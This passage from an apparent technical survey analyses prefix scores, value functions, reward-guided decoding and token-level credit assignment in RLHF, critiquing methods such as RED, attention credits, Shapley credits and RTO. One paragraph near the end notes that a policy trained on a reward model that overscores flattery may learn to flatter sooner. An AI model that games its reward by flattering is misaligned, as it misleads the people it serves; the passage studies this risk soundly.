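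With the Llama model, the smoothness and lookahead terms worked better together than alone. Used together at small weights, they raised accuracy on first halves to 84.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on complete responses. The smoothness term alone reached 82.1% on first halves, but at a weight that lowered accuracy on complete responses to 91.5%. The lookahead term alone reached 80.3% on first halves and 92.0% on complete responses.

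The 88.9% figure also depends on the dataset. In Skywork's pairs, the first half of a response evidently gives strong clues to the winner. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the new method picked 66.1% of winners from first halves and 72.5% from complete responses, while the ordinary model picked 53.3% from first halves. A coherent model trained on Skywork's data and tested on Anthropic's picked 58.0% from first halves and 62.6% from complete responses. Prefix scores therefore transfer to new data about as poorly as final scores do.

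### Whether the scores are really expectations

Nikulkov finds that the remaining error, the final score minus the prefix score, correlates positively with the prefix score. Prefixes with high scores tend to finish higher still and those with low scores lower still, so the prefix scores are too close to the average. If they were exact expectations of the final score, the error could not be predicted from them.

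He also reports that the scores start too low for responses that go on to win and too high for those that lose. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because even exact expectations would show the same pattern. For example, a forecaster who correctly gives two teams even chances at kick-off will have underestimated whichever team wins.

The scores often jump at the token that ends the response. Until then, the response could still make a mistake or supply a missing fact. In one example, a model was asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. In a different answer, the score also fell at an extra eleventh number.

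Like any value function, the scores also depend on the policy that writes the rest of the response. Nikulkov's scores are based on continuations like those in the preference data. These data usually contain only one continuation of any long prefix, so the network has to estimate the average over continuations from similar prefixes.

*Process reward models* for mathematics can avoid this last problem by sampling more continuations. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the chance that the final answer is correct given the solution so far, and learns it from a finite number of continuations. The estimates are still noisy. With eight samples and a true success rate of one half, the standard error is 0.18.

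### Finding mistakes and replacing the value model

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter coherent model on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct, and flagged a step as wrong if the score fell too far. Its average F1 score, which balances accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, was 44.9. The best DPO-style model trained on the same data scored 43.2. Some models trained with step labels did worse than both, but the best of similar size, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 73.5. Labels on final answers are a poor substitute for good step labels. The subject matter of the training data is also important, since a coherent model trained on Skywork's general preference data scored only 23.7.

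In ordinary PPO, a separate network learns the value function during training. Nikulkov instead used one frozen coherent model both to score responses and to estimate the values of prefixes. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced peak memory from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes and the time per training step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. A separate reward model scored the responses about as highly as those from ordinary PPO. In a variant with a small trainable adapter for the values, an AI judge preferred the variant's answers in 33.7% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order of the answers.

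These savings are useful, but the experiment is a weak test of the prefix scores' accuracy. In these runs, PPO weighted each token by the final score minus the value of the prefix before it. Subtracting a number that depends only on the earlier text leaves REINFORCE's average update unchanged, so errors in the prefix scores would mainly add noise rather than teach the model the wrong behaviour. ProcessBench is a harder test because each decision depends directly on the change in score.

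### Steering a model while it writes

Reward-guided decoding, which steers a fixed language model token by token, depends more heavily on prefix scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still presents the weighting rule described earlier as the general form. To save time, a program can score only the most likely candidates, as *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) does with a value function.

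The two-letter example shows how much good prefix scores can help. With the same settings as before, steering every letter by the average final scores produces a good reply 61% of the time, compared with 43% when steering only the last letter and 62% for the best model under the KL penalty.

Rashid and colleagues, who proved that training on complete responses can leave prefix scores arbitrary, also tested such scores in practice. They compared ARGS, which applies an ordinary sequence-level reward model to prefixes, with their own method, which uses a reward model trained on prefixes. They scored summaries of Reddit posts with a separate reward model. Unguided text averaged −0.11. When both methods always chose the best-scoring token, ARGS averaged 1.57 and their method 2.06. Their method averaged 2.36 when it sampled tokens instead, close to the 2.41 of a model trained with PPO.

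The ordinary prefix scores were therefore far from arbitrary on this task, and prefix training improved on them. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On dialogue, ARGS scored −0.97 and prefix training −0.88, with standard errors of about 0.2. Generating ten complete responses and keeping the best scored 0.17. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, while prefix training raised it to 33.2. These differences are also smaller than the reported margins of error.

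In mathematics, the benefit of prefix scores depended on the decoding method. In Xie and colleagues' tests on grade-school problems, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 61.5% without guidance and 55.0% with ARGS. Their reward model, SP-PRM, raised the ARGS result only to 61.0%. Beam search, which keeps the best-scoring partial solutions at each step, worked better. When beam search scored every token, the model solved 63.5% with an ordinary reward model and 66.0% with SP-PRM. Scoring longer chunks raised these figures to 65.5% and 68.0%.

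SP-PRM also gives each prefix the label of its complete response, but it uses a second, larger reward model to filter the labels. It drops pairs that the second model ranks the other way and gives the rest more weight when that model is more confident, so a pair with a score gap of 3 counts about three and a half times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. When the labels were not filtered, GPT-4 rated ARGS below unguided decoding on dialogue, and one recipe ended with repeated words. Token-level beam search still did better than unguided decoding, but by less than with the filter.

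Part of SP-PRM's benefit is probably unrelated to prefixes. SP-PRM also improved best-of-N sampling, which generates several complete responses and keeps the best, without ever scoring unfinished text. With 64 responses per prompt, GPT-4 rated the selected response at least as good as unguided text 75% of the time with SP-PRM, compared with 70% for the original reward model. The additional training may have made the reward model better suited to the task.

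Xie and colleagues also set too strict a standard by requiring the better of two responses to have prefix scores at least as high as the other's at every length. The strings aaa and baa both score 0, so this rule would require a and b to have equal scores. The prefix scores then could not show that opening with a caveat is better. A value function rightly breaks this rule because an opening can be promising even if some of its continuations fail.

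### The average completion or the best one

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue that average values can mislead a decoder. Suppose the reference model completes one prefix half the time with a response that scores 6 and half the time with one that scores −6, and always completes a second prefix with a response that scores 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a decoder that follows them will favour the second prefix, even though the best response begins with the first. They propose scoring each prefix by its best completion instead, and making values independent of the reference model.

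For RLHF, this overcorrects. Under the KL penalty, the right value is U(s), which gives extra weight to good completions without ignoring the rest. With β at 1, U is 5.3 for the first prefix and 4 for the second, so the first is better. With β at 10, U is 1.7 for the first prefix, so the second is better. A decoder can reliably produce the good completion if it may change the reference model a great deal, but not if it must stay close to it, so the values have to depend on the reference model.

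The 2025 method's reward model, FaRMA, scores every possible next token in one call, whereas the earlier method needs a call for each candidate. FaRMA learns from ordinary comparisons and from a second loss that pulls each prefix score towards the highest score among the possible next tokens. Generating 100 summaries with FaRMA took 5 minutes and gave an average reward of 2.05, compared with 31 minutes and 1.56 for the earlier method. PPO also reached 2.05, but it required training the language model.

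Taking the highest score is risky because most possible next tokens never follow a given prefix in the training data, so the highest score may belong to a token that was scored too high by mistake. Rashid and colleagues assume unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network when they prove that their method ranks promising prefixes correctly.

### Temporal differences with step labels

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal differences to train process reward models for mathematics. Each step is a paragraph of the solution, and its target combines a reward for that step with the model's own score for a later step. Unlike Nikulkov's method, *TDRM* requires a label for whether each step is correct. The reward for a step also depends on its length.

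The resulting scores changed more smoothly than those of an ordinary process reward model. The average mismatch between a score and its temporal-difference target was 0.174, compared with 0.281. This doesn't show that the scores were more accurate, because a model that gave every step the same score would be perfectly smooth, and a good model's score should change abruptly at a serious mistake.

Choosing among complete solutions is a better test. When the reward models picked one of 1,024 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the model trained with temporal differences chose correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for an ordinary process reward model and 54.8% for an outcome reward model. When they picked from only 128 solutions by a different language model, the ordinary process reward model did slightly better than the temporal-difference model, at 44.4% against 43.2%.

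Zhang and colleagues also used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, together with a check of the final answer. Across five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 47.6% with both and 44.9% with the check alone. The main comparison has no run that combines the check with an ordinary process reward model, so the gain may come from mixing two kinds of reward rather than from temporal-difference training. The best mixture gave the process score a weight of 20%. With an ordinary process reward model as the only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 29.6% to 0.2%.

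Even the combined method used only one score per solution from the process reward model, the one at the next-to-last step. GRPO then gave every token in the solution the same weight.

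## Dividing one final score among the tokens

Credit assignment means working out how much each token contributed to the final score. GRPO avoids the problem by giving every token in a response the same weight. Several newer methods use reward redistribution, which replaces the final score with per-token rewards that add up to it. Redistribution can make training faster, but some versions push training in the wrong direction because they compute a token's reward from text that comes after it.

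### Why one score is a noisy signal

REINFORCE weights every token in a response by the final score. The string aab scores 1, so training makes all three of its letters more likely, including the second a. That a was a poor choice because b would have guaranteed success, whereas after a, success depended on the third letter. The model learns this only when training samples other strings, such as aaa, which scores 0.

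The size of this noise is easy to calculate for the first letter. Suppose P(a) = σ(θ) and θ = 0, so a and b are equally likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is then ½ for a and −½ for b, and each sampled string gives an update equal to its weight times this gradient. The table compares three choices of weight when the model also picks the other letters with equal probability.

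| Weight on the opening letter | Possible updates | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 1/2, 0 | 3/16 | 0.059 |
| Final score minus 3/8 | 5/16, 3/16, −3/16 | 3/16 | 0.023 |
| Change in the prefix's value | 3/16 | 3/16 | 0 |

All three have the same average, so they all train the model correctly in the long run. Subtracting 3/8, the average score for the prompt, removes 60% of the variance. The last row has no variance because it leaves out what happened after the opening letter. In a real response of 500 tokens, the final score also depends on the random choice of the other 499 tokens, so a single token's effect is much harder to detect.

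### Baselines and value functions

A number subtracted from the score in this way is a baseline. Any baseline that depends only on the prefix leaves the average update unchanged. If c is such a number and s is the prefix, its average contribution at the next token k is

Σₖ π(k | s) · c · ∇ log π(k | s) = c · ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = c · ∇1 = 0.

GRPO uses one baseline per prompt, the average score of the group of responses sampled for it. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes two similar methods. RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the others in its group, while ReMax compares it with the score of a single response built by choosing the model's most likely token at each step. None of the three methods needs a value network, which is typically as large as the language model.

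He and colleagues also treat GRPO's division by the standard deviation as a change in the learning rate. However, the standard deviation differs between prompts, so the division changes how much each prompt matters. It multiplies the weights by 3.0 if one answer in eight is correct and by 2.0 if half are.

PPO uses a value network to estimate a separate baseline for every prefix. Write sₜ for the prefix after t tokens and V(sₜ) for its value under the current model, with V of a complete response equal to its score. The change in value at token t is

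δₜ = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁).

For the reply aab, the expected score is 3/8 at the prompt, then 3/4, 1/2 and 1 after each successive token. The first a therefore gets a credit of +3/8, the second a gets −1/4 and the final b gets +1/2. These credits add up to 5/8, which is the final score of 1 minus the prompt's value of 3/8.

In practice, PPO combines the change at token t, δₜ, with later changes. The weight on token t is δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ between 0 and 1.

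| λ | First a | Second a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.589 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The second a gets a negative weight only in the first row. With λ at 1, the weight is the final score minus the value of the prefix, so a letter gets credit for good luck in later letters. As in REINFORCE, strings that continue aa with another a correct this on average. A small λ reduces the noise but relies on the value network, whose errors bias the update. He and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range. At those settings, PPO works mostly by subtracting a good baseline and much less by evaluating individual tokens.

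Early tokens still get noisier weights than late ones. With exact values and λ at 1, the variance of the weight averages 0.23 for the first letter, 0.09 for the second and 0.06 for the third, because less is left to chance as the string grows. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *S2T-RLHF* that early tokens have noisier weights, but their formula multiplies the score by γ once for each remaining token, which would make the score's contribution to early weights smaller when γ is below 1.

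Sampling can give better estimates of V than a network. TRePO, proposed by He and colleagues, picks some positions in a response, generates several new continuations from each, and uses their average score as the value at that position. It interpolates the values at the other positions. In the two-letter example, enough samples would give the credits +3/8, −1/4 and +1/2. The sampling adds generation time, since eight continuations from each of ten positions means 80 extra samples for one response. He and colleagues report no experiments with TRePO, but they note that VinePPO, which estimates values the same way for mathematics, improved on PPO.

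### The final score already gives the right average

He et al. make a strong argument that language models do not need token rewards. They assume that every token has a true but unknown reward, which depends on the prefix and the token, and that these rewards add up to the response's score. Under this assumption, they prove that the score alone gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient.

The proof needs only the baseline argument above. Policy-gradient methods usually weight a token by the rewards from that token onwards, since a token can't affect rewards that came before it. He and colleagues add back the earlier rewards, which depend only on the prefix and so act as a baseline, contributing nothing to the gradient on average. Each token's weight is then the sum of all the rewards, which is the score.

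The result also explains why training can work even when comparisons leave some rewards undetermined. The earlier assignment, for example, adds 5 for opening with b and subtracts it at the last letter. After an opening b, the remaining rewards therefore total 5 less than under the original assignment, whichever letters follow. Because every choice shifts by the same amount, the average update is the same.

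But an unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to be useful, and the title *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need* does not reflect this. He and colleagues do expect PPO and TRePO to learn faster than GRPO because their baselines depend on the prefix. In support, they cite a comparison on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, where PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems with Code Llama 34B and repeated rounds of DPO solved 3.2%. They attribute the gap to PPO's better use of token-level information. But supervised training alone had reached 15.2%, so DPO made the model much worse, and poor credit assignment does not obviously explain that drop.

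### Paying for changes in the prefix score

Much of the work on redistribution comes from RUDDER, a 2019 method for control problems with delayed rewards. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes two ideas from it. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in how they distribute rewards and have the same expected return. Such processes have the same best policies, so a designer can move rewards to earlier steps without changing which policies are best. According to *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), RUDDER aims for a redistribution that makes the expected future reward zero. The credits +3/8, −1/4 and +1/2 have this property because each is a change in value that already includes the reward expected from later letters.

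Li and colleagues apply the idea to an ordinary sequence-level reward model, in a method first called R3HF and later RED. Like Early and colleagues with their final-state model, they take the difference between successive outputs as the reward for each token:

dₜ = r(sₜ) − r(sₜ₋₁).

The token rewards add up to the final score minus the reward model's output for the prompt alone. That output is the same for every response to the prompt, so the method is potential shaping and doesn't change which model is best. Li and colleagues call these rewards non-Markovian because they depend on the previous prefix as well as the current one. But they are Markovian on the prefix tree, because the current prefix contains the previous one.

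The redistributed rewards from token t onwards add up to r(x, y) − r(sₜ₋₁), so with λ at 1 the method just uses the prefix score as a baseline. It also changes nothing if PPO's value network is perfect, because the network would then learn V(s) − r(s) as the value of each unfinished prefix, and the prefix scores would cancel in each δₜ. The method can therefore help only when the value network has errors. If the prefix score is already close to V, the network has little left to learn.

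Prefix scores can also make learning harder. In an earlier example, the reward model output 5 after a, −3 after ab and 1 after aba. The remaining rewards sum to −4 from the second letter of aba and to 4 from the third, although the final score is 1. A value network can learn to cancel these swings, and the best policy is unaffected, but learning may take longer.

The LLaMA-7B results depend heavily on which models are compared. The first experiment used 5,000 examples from Nectar, a dataset of general chat prompts, to train the reward model and another 5,000 for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with redistributed rewards to the starting model 59.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for ordinary PPO. When GPT-4 compared the two trained models directly, the gap was much smaller.

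| Task and method | Redistribution wins | Tie | Ordinary training wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, PPO | 23.5% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Reddit summaries, PPO | 47.5% | 10% | 42.5% |
| Safety, weighted sum of two scores | 33.5% | 50% | 16.5% |
| Safety, Lagrangian method | 18.5% | 63% | 17.5% |

The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 comparisons per row. If so, the Nectar result is 47 wins against 35, a gap that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 also ranked the responses in Nectar, so it supplied both the training preferences and the verdicts. In the last row, redistribution lowered the learned cost model's average harm score from 0.32 to −0.29, but GPT-4's verdicts showed almost no difference. The best result is for safety training with a weighted sum of two scores, where redistribution won twice as often as it lost.

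With Llama 3 8B, redistribution raised the average reward on Nectar from 3.74 to 3.98 and slightly lowered it on Reddit summaries, from 2.62 to 2.57. Li and colleagues also tried splitting the score equally among the tokens, which did worse than assigning it all at the end.

### When a token's reward depends on later text

Any exact redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged, because that policy depends only on the total reward for each response. Training may still not move towards it, because PPO leaves out past rewards when it weights a token. The condition under which leaving them out is safe is deduced here from the gradient formula, not taken from the papers on these methods.

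Let the token rewards d₁, …, d_T add up to r(x, y). The rewards from token t onwards are

dₜ + … + d_T = r(x, y) − (d₁ + … + dₜ₋₁).

By the argument for baselines, the term in brackets has no effect on average if the prefix sₜ₋₁ determines it. This is the case when each reward depends only on the prefix and the token just written. But if d₁ depends on how the response ends, the term in brackets can differ between one choice of token t and another. The average update then differs from the true gradient by

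−E[ Σₜ (d₁ + … + dₜ₋₁) · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ₋₁) ],

which is generally not zero.

Keeping the past rewards would remove this bias, but then every token's weight would be the full score, so the redistribution would have no effect. A more accurate value network would not help either, because it would still estimate the wrong quantity.

### Attention weights

When the reward model computes its score at the last token, the attention weights in its last layer set how much it draws on each earlier token. Chan and colleagues average these weights over the parts of that layer and rescale them to add up to one over the response. Token t then gets

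dₜ = αₜ · r(x, y),

where αₜ is its attention weight. They often mix these rewards with the usual reward at the end, in proportions that keep the total equal to the score. The reward model already computes the weights, so the method costs almost nothing.

Chan and colleagues state that dividing the final score among the tokens in proportion to attention is potential shaping. Their proof defines the potential as the finished response's score times the attention on the tokens written so far. But a potential must have a single value for each prefix, and this one can have several because it depends on how the response ends. For example, the prefix aa can lead to a score of 0 or 1, with different attention weights in each case.

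They note that the rest of the response is fixed if the model always picks its most likely token, and that one can take averages when it samples. Neither point makes the proof valid for ordinary training. Always picking the most likely token produces only one response to each prompt, so training has no other responses to compare it with. Averaging gives a proper potential, but the rewards used in training come from the sampled response and don't equal the changes in that average.

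The bias can reverse what the model learns. Adding 1 to every score in the two-letter example makes no difference in ordinary RLHF, and it gives aab a score of 2 and aaa a score of 1. If the reward model puts 20% of its attention on the last letter of aab and 60% on the last letter of aaa, the last letter receives a reward of 0.4 in aab and 0.6 in aaa. Training at the prefix aa then favours aaa, the worse string. These attention weights are invented, and mixing in the usual final reward would weaken the effect.

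Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings, including dialogue, and sometimes a better final result. Li and colleagues found that the method did worse than ordinary PPO on Nectar, and suggest that attention does not reflect how much each token contributes to the reward model's score. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add that attention weights are never negative, so a harmful phrase in a high-scoring response still gets a positive reward. In their film review example, much of the credit goes to the final full stop.

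### Shapley values

Cao and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They treat the parts of a response as players. For a set S of parts, v(S) is the reward model's score when blanks replace all the others. The credit for part i is

Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where N is the number of parts. This is the average change in score when the parts appear one at a time in a random order and part i joins those already there. The credits add up to the score of the full response and can be negative.

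For the two-letter example, we assume the reward model applies the usual rule to the remaining letters, so a blank followed by ab counts as ab and scores 1. The b in aab adds a point whenever it comes after at least one a. This happens in four of the six orders in which the letters can be added, so its credit is 2/3. The table compares Shapley credits with changes in value for the four strings that start with a.

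| String | Shapley credits | Changes in value |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0, 0, 0 | 3/8, −1/4, −1/2 |
| aab | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 3/8, −1/4, 1/2 |
| aba | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3/8, 1/4, 0 |
| abb | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/8, 1/4, 0 |

The two columns measure different things. The second a in aab gets a positive Shapley credit because it could serve as the caveat if the first were missing. Its change in value is negative because b would have been a better choice at that point. Shapley credits measure how much each token contributed to a finished text's score, whereas training needs a measure of which choices made a good score more likely.

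The credit for an opening a is 0, 1/6, 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the letters that follow, so the bias derived above applies. After an opening a, the model should learn to write b, because ab always succeeds and aa succeeds half the time. But the Shapley credits for the second and third letters add up to 0 for aaa and 5/6 for aab, an average of 5/12. They add up to 1/2 for aba and 1/3 for abb, which is also an average of 5/12. The update for the second letter is therefore zero on average, and the model doesn't learn to prefer b. In two of their three tasks, Cao and colleagues give 80% of the reward as Shapley credits and 20% at the end, which would restore a fifth of the correct update here.

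The paper correctly proves that the token rewards add up to the original score for every response, which makes the two objectives identical. It describes the method as potential shaping but never names a potential, and equal totals don't guarantee that PPO's updates are unbiased.

The method nevertheless did well in their experiments. The table gives average rewards on test prompts over five runs, as scored by the reward model used in training.

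| Task and language model | Score at the end | Equal split | Shapley credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful dialogue, OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

AI judges also preferred the Shapley-trained models. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their summaries over ordinary RLHF's 61.2% of the time and over the attention method's 60.3%. For dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo chose their responses 56.3% and 54.9% of the time, respectively. The judges' choices are better evidence of quality than the rewards, because a method that optimises a score more effectively will raise that score even if the text gets no better.

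These gains are consistent with the argument about bias, because an update that is wrong on average can still be useful if it is much less noisy, especially early in training. The bias also depends on the text. If blanking out a phrase such as "deeply powerful" has about the same effect however the review continues, the phrase's credit hardly depends on later tokens. The two-letter score is a hard case because the letters interact strongly.

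Another problem is that reward models are never trained on texts with missing parts. Cao and colleagues say it would be better to have the current language model fill in those parts and average the resulting scores, but this would require far more computation.

### Larger units than tokens

Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every subset of a response's parts, and 20 parts have over a million subsets. Cao and colleagues therefore use phrases or sentences as the parts for longer responses. They also use an approximation called Owen values, which is computed mostly by adding or removing whole groups of parts. On Reddit summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the rewards were similar. For the same computing time, training with phrases did better than ordinary training and the attention method, while training with single tokens did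 worse than the attention method.

Longer segments lose detail. If the first two letters of aab form one segment, its change in value is 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8, which hides the poor choice of the second a. How a method finds segments also matters. Cao and colleagues parse the finished text into phrases, so later words can affect where a phrase ends. A method could instead end a segment at each full stop and reward it with the change in prefix score since the previous full stop, which would be potential shaping at the level of sentences. MA-RLHF also groups tokens, but it treats each group as a single action, so there are fewer decisions to assign credit to.

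Chen and colleagues argue that people judge responses by their sentences, so dividing a noisy score among units smaller than a sentence can make training unstable. Their method has two stages.

1. For each sentence, they make up to three variants by deleting a single word and record how the score and the sentence's internal vector change. A regression turns these changes into an influence vector. A bargaining formula from game theory then uses the vectors to give each sentence a share of the score.
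2. A small network, trained along with the language model, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

The bargaining formula does not distinguish between good and bad influence. If the influence vectors of two sentences are at right angles, the sentences' shares of the reward are proportional to the vectors' lengths. If those lengths are 3 and 1, the first sentence gets 75% of the reward and the second gets 25%, even if the first lowered the score.

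In the actual training code, the shares only adjust the size of a single weight for the response. If A is the response's score minus a baseline, wₜ the token's share and w̄ the average share, the weight on token t is

A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip(wₜ / w̄) ].

Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment and clip keeps the ratio within fixed limits. Since the shares are never negative, every token in a response still gets a weight with the same sign, which Chen and colleagues criticise in ordinary RLHF. The shares also depend on the finished response, so the update can be biased. After ab, for example, either last letter leads to a score of 1, but if b tends to get a larger share than a, training will favour b.

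Gemma-2-9B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4o-mini preferred the new method to ordinary RLHF in about 53% of comparisons and RLHF in 36.5%. It also preferred the new method to Shapley credits, by about 48% to 43%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the lead over Shapley credits was smaller, about 46% to 44%.

The evidence for greater stability is weaker. Early in training, PPO's objective changed by an average of 0.001 per step, compared with 0.011 for ordinary RLHF, but the standard deviations were 0.013 and 0.034. Late in training, the averages were 0.007 and 0.011. Each method had only three runs.

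*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses a weighting that may avoid this bias. It deals with training on several rewards at once, such as when a model must write a database query that has the right format and returns the right result. If the query selects one wrong column, a shared weight can still reward the whole query for its good format. For each reward, the method runs the finished response through the model twice, once with information such as the reference answer and once without it. It then puts most of that reward's weight on the tokens where the two sets of predictions differ most.

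The model predicts each token from the text before it, so the difference depends on the prefix and the added information, not on later tokens. Multiplying a weight by such a number changes how fast the model learns at each prefix but not the direction of the average update there. This would not hold exactly if the method rescaled the numbers over the whole response.

### Adding a second score

Zhong and colleagues' reinforced token optimisation (RTO) uses the token rewards implicit in a DPO-trained model. Each reward depends only on the prefix and the token, so PPO does not need to track past rewards.

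RTO, however, adds these rewards to the usual final score, so the total changes. Summed over a response, the DPO rewards give a second estimate of how good the response is. If this estimate agreed perfectly with the score and had the same scale, the total would be twice the score minus a constant for the prompt. Doubling the score has the same effect on the best model as halving β, so the model would move further from the reference model. If the estimates disagree, the best model is a compromise between them.

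RTO's large gain over ordinary PPO may therefore come from the second estimate as well as from better credit assignment. He et al. raise the same question about methods of this kind, and expect from their theory that the stronger total reward matters more. A direct test would give PPO the sum of the DPO rewards at the last token and compare its performance with RTO's. The totals would be the same, so any difference would come from the timing of the rewards.

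### What redistribution can change

The methods differ in whether the token rewards add up to the final score and whether each token's reward is fixed as soon as the model writes that token. Both differences matter for training.

| Method | Same total, up to a constant | Settled at once | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in prefix score | yes | yes | correct |
| Attention weights | yes | no | can be biased |
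| Shapley credits | yes | no | can be biased |
| DPO rewards added to the score | no | yes | correct for a different goal |
| Sentence and token shares | not applicable, since they rescale one weight | no | can be biased |

The results on Reddit summaries suggest that redistribution can have a large practical effect. The average reward was 1.60 when the whole score was given at the end and 4.35 with Shapley credits, although both methods have the same best model. The first run may have stopped far from that model. Part of the gap could also come from the Shapley run moving further from the reference model, since these averages leave out the KL penalty. Cao and colleagues found that Shapley credits gave a higher reward at the same distance from the reference model, but they report that comparison only for film reviews.

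Redistributing a fixed score adds no information about what people want. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, every method in the table that keeps the total will still reward flattering responses too much, and a policy trained with a faster method may learn to flatter sooner. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method.

To use Shapley or attention credits without the bias, a developer could train a network to predict, from the prefix alone, how much credit the prefix's tokens will have earned by the end of the response. Using that prediction as a potential, with the actual score at the end, would keep the average update correct. Like a value network, this network would have to learn from noisy examples, so it would be worth training only if the credits were easier to predict than the final score.

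## How much data a history-dependent reward requires

Learning a score for whole responses takes data, and so does finding responses that earn a high one. Two theoretical results reach different but compatible conclusions about how much data is needed when feedback comes only at the end of an episode, because they make different assumptions about what counts as a state. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, describe a task in which the amount grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from an episode's total reward is no harder than learning from a reward at every step, up to polynomial factors in the length.

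### Raters with hidden states

A rater may find the opening of a reply funny and the middle tedious, and that mood affects how they take the ending. Kausik and colleagues call the mood an internal state. At step h, the text so far is sₕ, the model picks aₕ, and the rater is in internal state uₕ, which can depend on everything before it, including earlier internal states. The reward is rₕ(sₕ, uₕ, aₕ).

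The learner never observes the reward or the internal state. It receives only feedback at certain steps, such as a thumbs-up that becomes more likely as the reward rises. When feedback comes only at the last step, this is RLHF with a sequence-level score. Another version of the framework replaces the thumbs-up with a choice between two responses. The framework also covers reward machines, whose states serve as the internal states.

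A combination lock shows why the timing of feedback matters. The lock has H digits with A options each, and its internal state is the sequence of digits dialled so far. In the easy version, a digit may click if it and all earlier digits are correct. If the clicks are reliable, a lock with three digits and ten options per digit takes at most 30 tries, because the learner can find the digits one at a time. In the hard version, the lock gives a signal only when the complete code is correct, so the learner may need up to 1,000 tries.

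Kausik and colleagues measure difficulty by a dimension, roughly the number of separate surprises a learner can meet before its predictions become reliable. They define a new dimension that accounts for settling early steps first. It equals A when feedback comes at every digit and is at least A^H − 2 when feedback comes only at the end.

They also state that every algorithm in the hard version has a regret of order √(A^H · T) over T episodes. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy. They treat each code as one arm of a bandit and apply a standard lower bound. That bound relies on wrong arms also giving reward sometimes, but a wrong code never opens this lock. One success therefore reveals the code, and regret stops growing. The stated rate is too high once T is far above A^H, but finding the code still takes on the order of A^H tries.

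### Learning step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues study a fixed set of n episodes, collected by some policy μ. Each episode of H steps comes with its total reward, scaled between 0 and 1. The learner has a list of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and picks the candidate whose totals fit the data best. Each candidate assigns a reward to each state-action pair, so the true reward has to be Markovian.

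Their Theorem 1 concerns the error when the learner uses the chosen candidate to predict the return of another policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every π,

| predicted return − true return | ≤ constant · H^(3/2) · √( C(π) · log(N / δ) / n ),

where N is the number of candidates. C(π) is the state-action concentrability, which measures how well the data cover π:

C(π) is the largest value of P(π is in s and takes a at step h) / P(μ is in s and takes a at step h) over all steps h, states s and actions a.

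If π always passes through a doorway that μ passes through one time in ten, C(π) is at least 10. Trajectory concentrability is the same kind of ratio for complete episodes:

C′(π) = the largest value, over all episodes τ, of P(π produces τ) / P(μ produces τ).

C′ is never smaller than C, and it can be exponentially larger. A small C is usually enough for a learner that observes the reward at every step, and the new result is that it is also enough for one that observes only the total reward.

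This is surprising because errors in the learned step rewards could cancel in every total in the data and then fail to cancel under a new policy. Shared states prevent this. Suppose two routes lead into a corridor and two lead out, and let e(i, j) be the error in the learned total for entering by route i and leaving by route j. Each error is the sum of one part from before the corridor and one part from after it, so

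e(2, 2) = e(2, 1) + e(1, 2) − e(1, 1).

If the learned reward is accurate for three of the combinations, it must also be fairly accurate for the fourth, even if no episode in the data contains that combination. The full proof extends this idea to every step and accounts for states that rarely appear in the data.

This inference fails for the two-letter score if the state is only the previous letter. From the scores of aaa, aab and baa, a learner would predict that bab scores 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, but it scores 0. On the prefix tree, aa and ba are different states, so the learner avoids this mistake but also learns nothing about bab from the other three strings.

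### Why the coefficients are equal on a prefix tree

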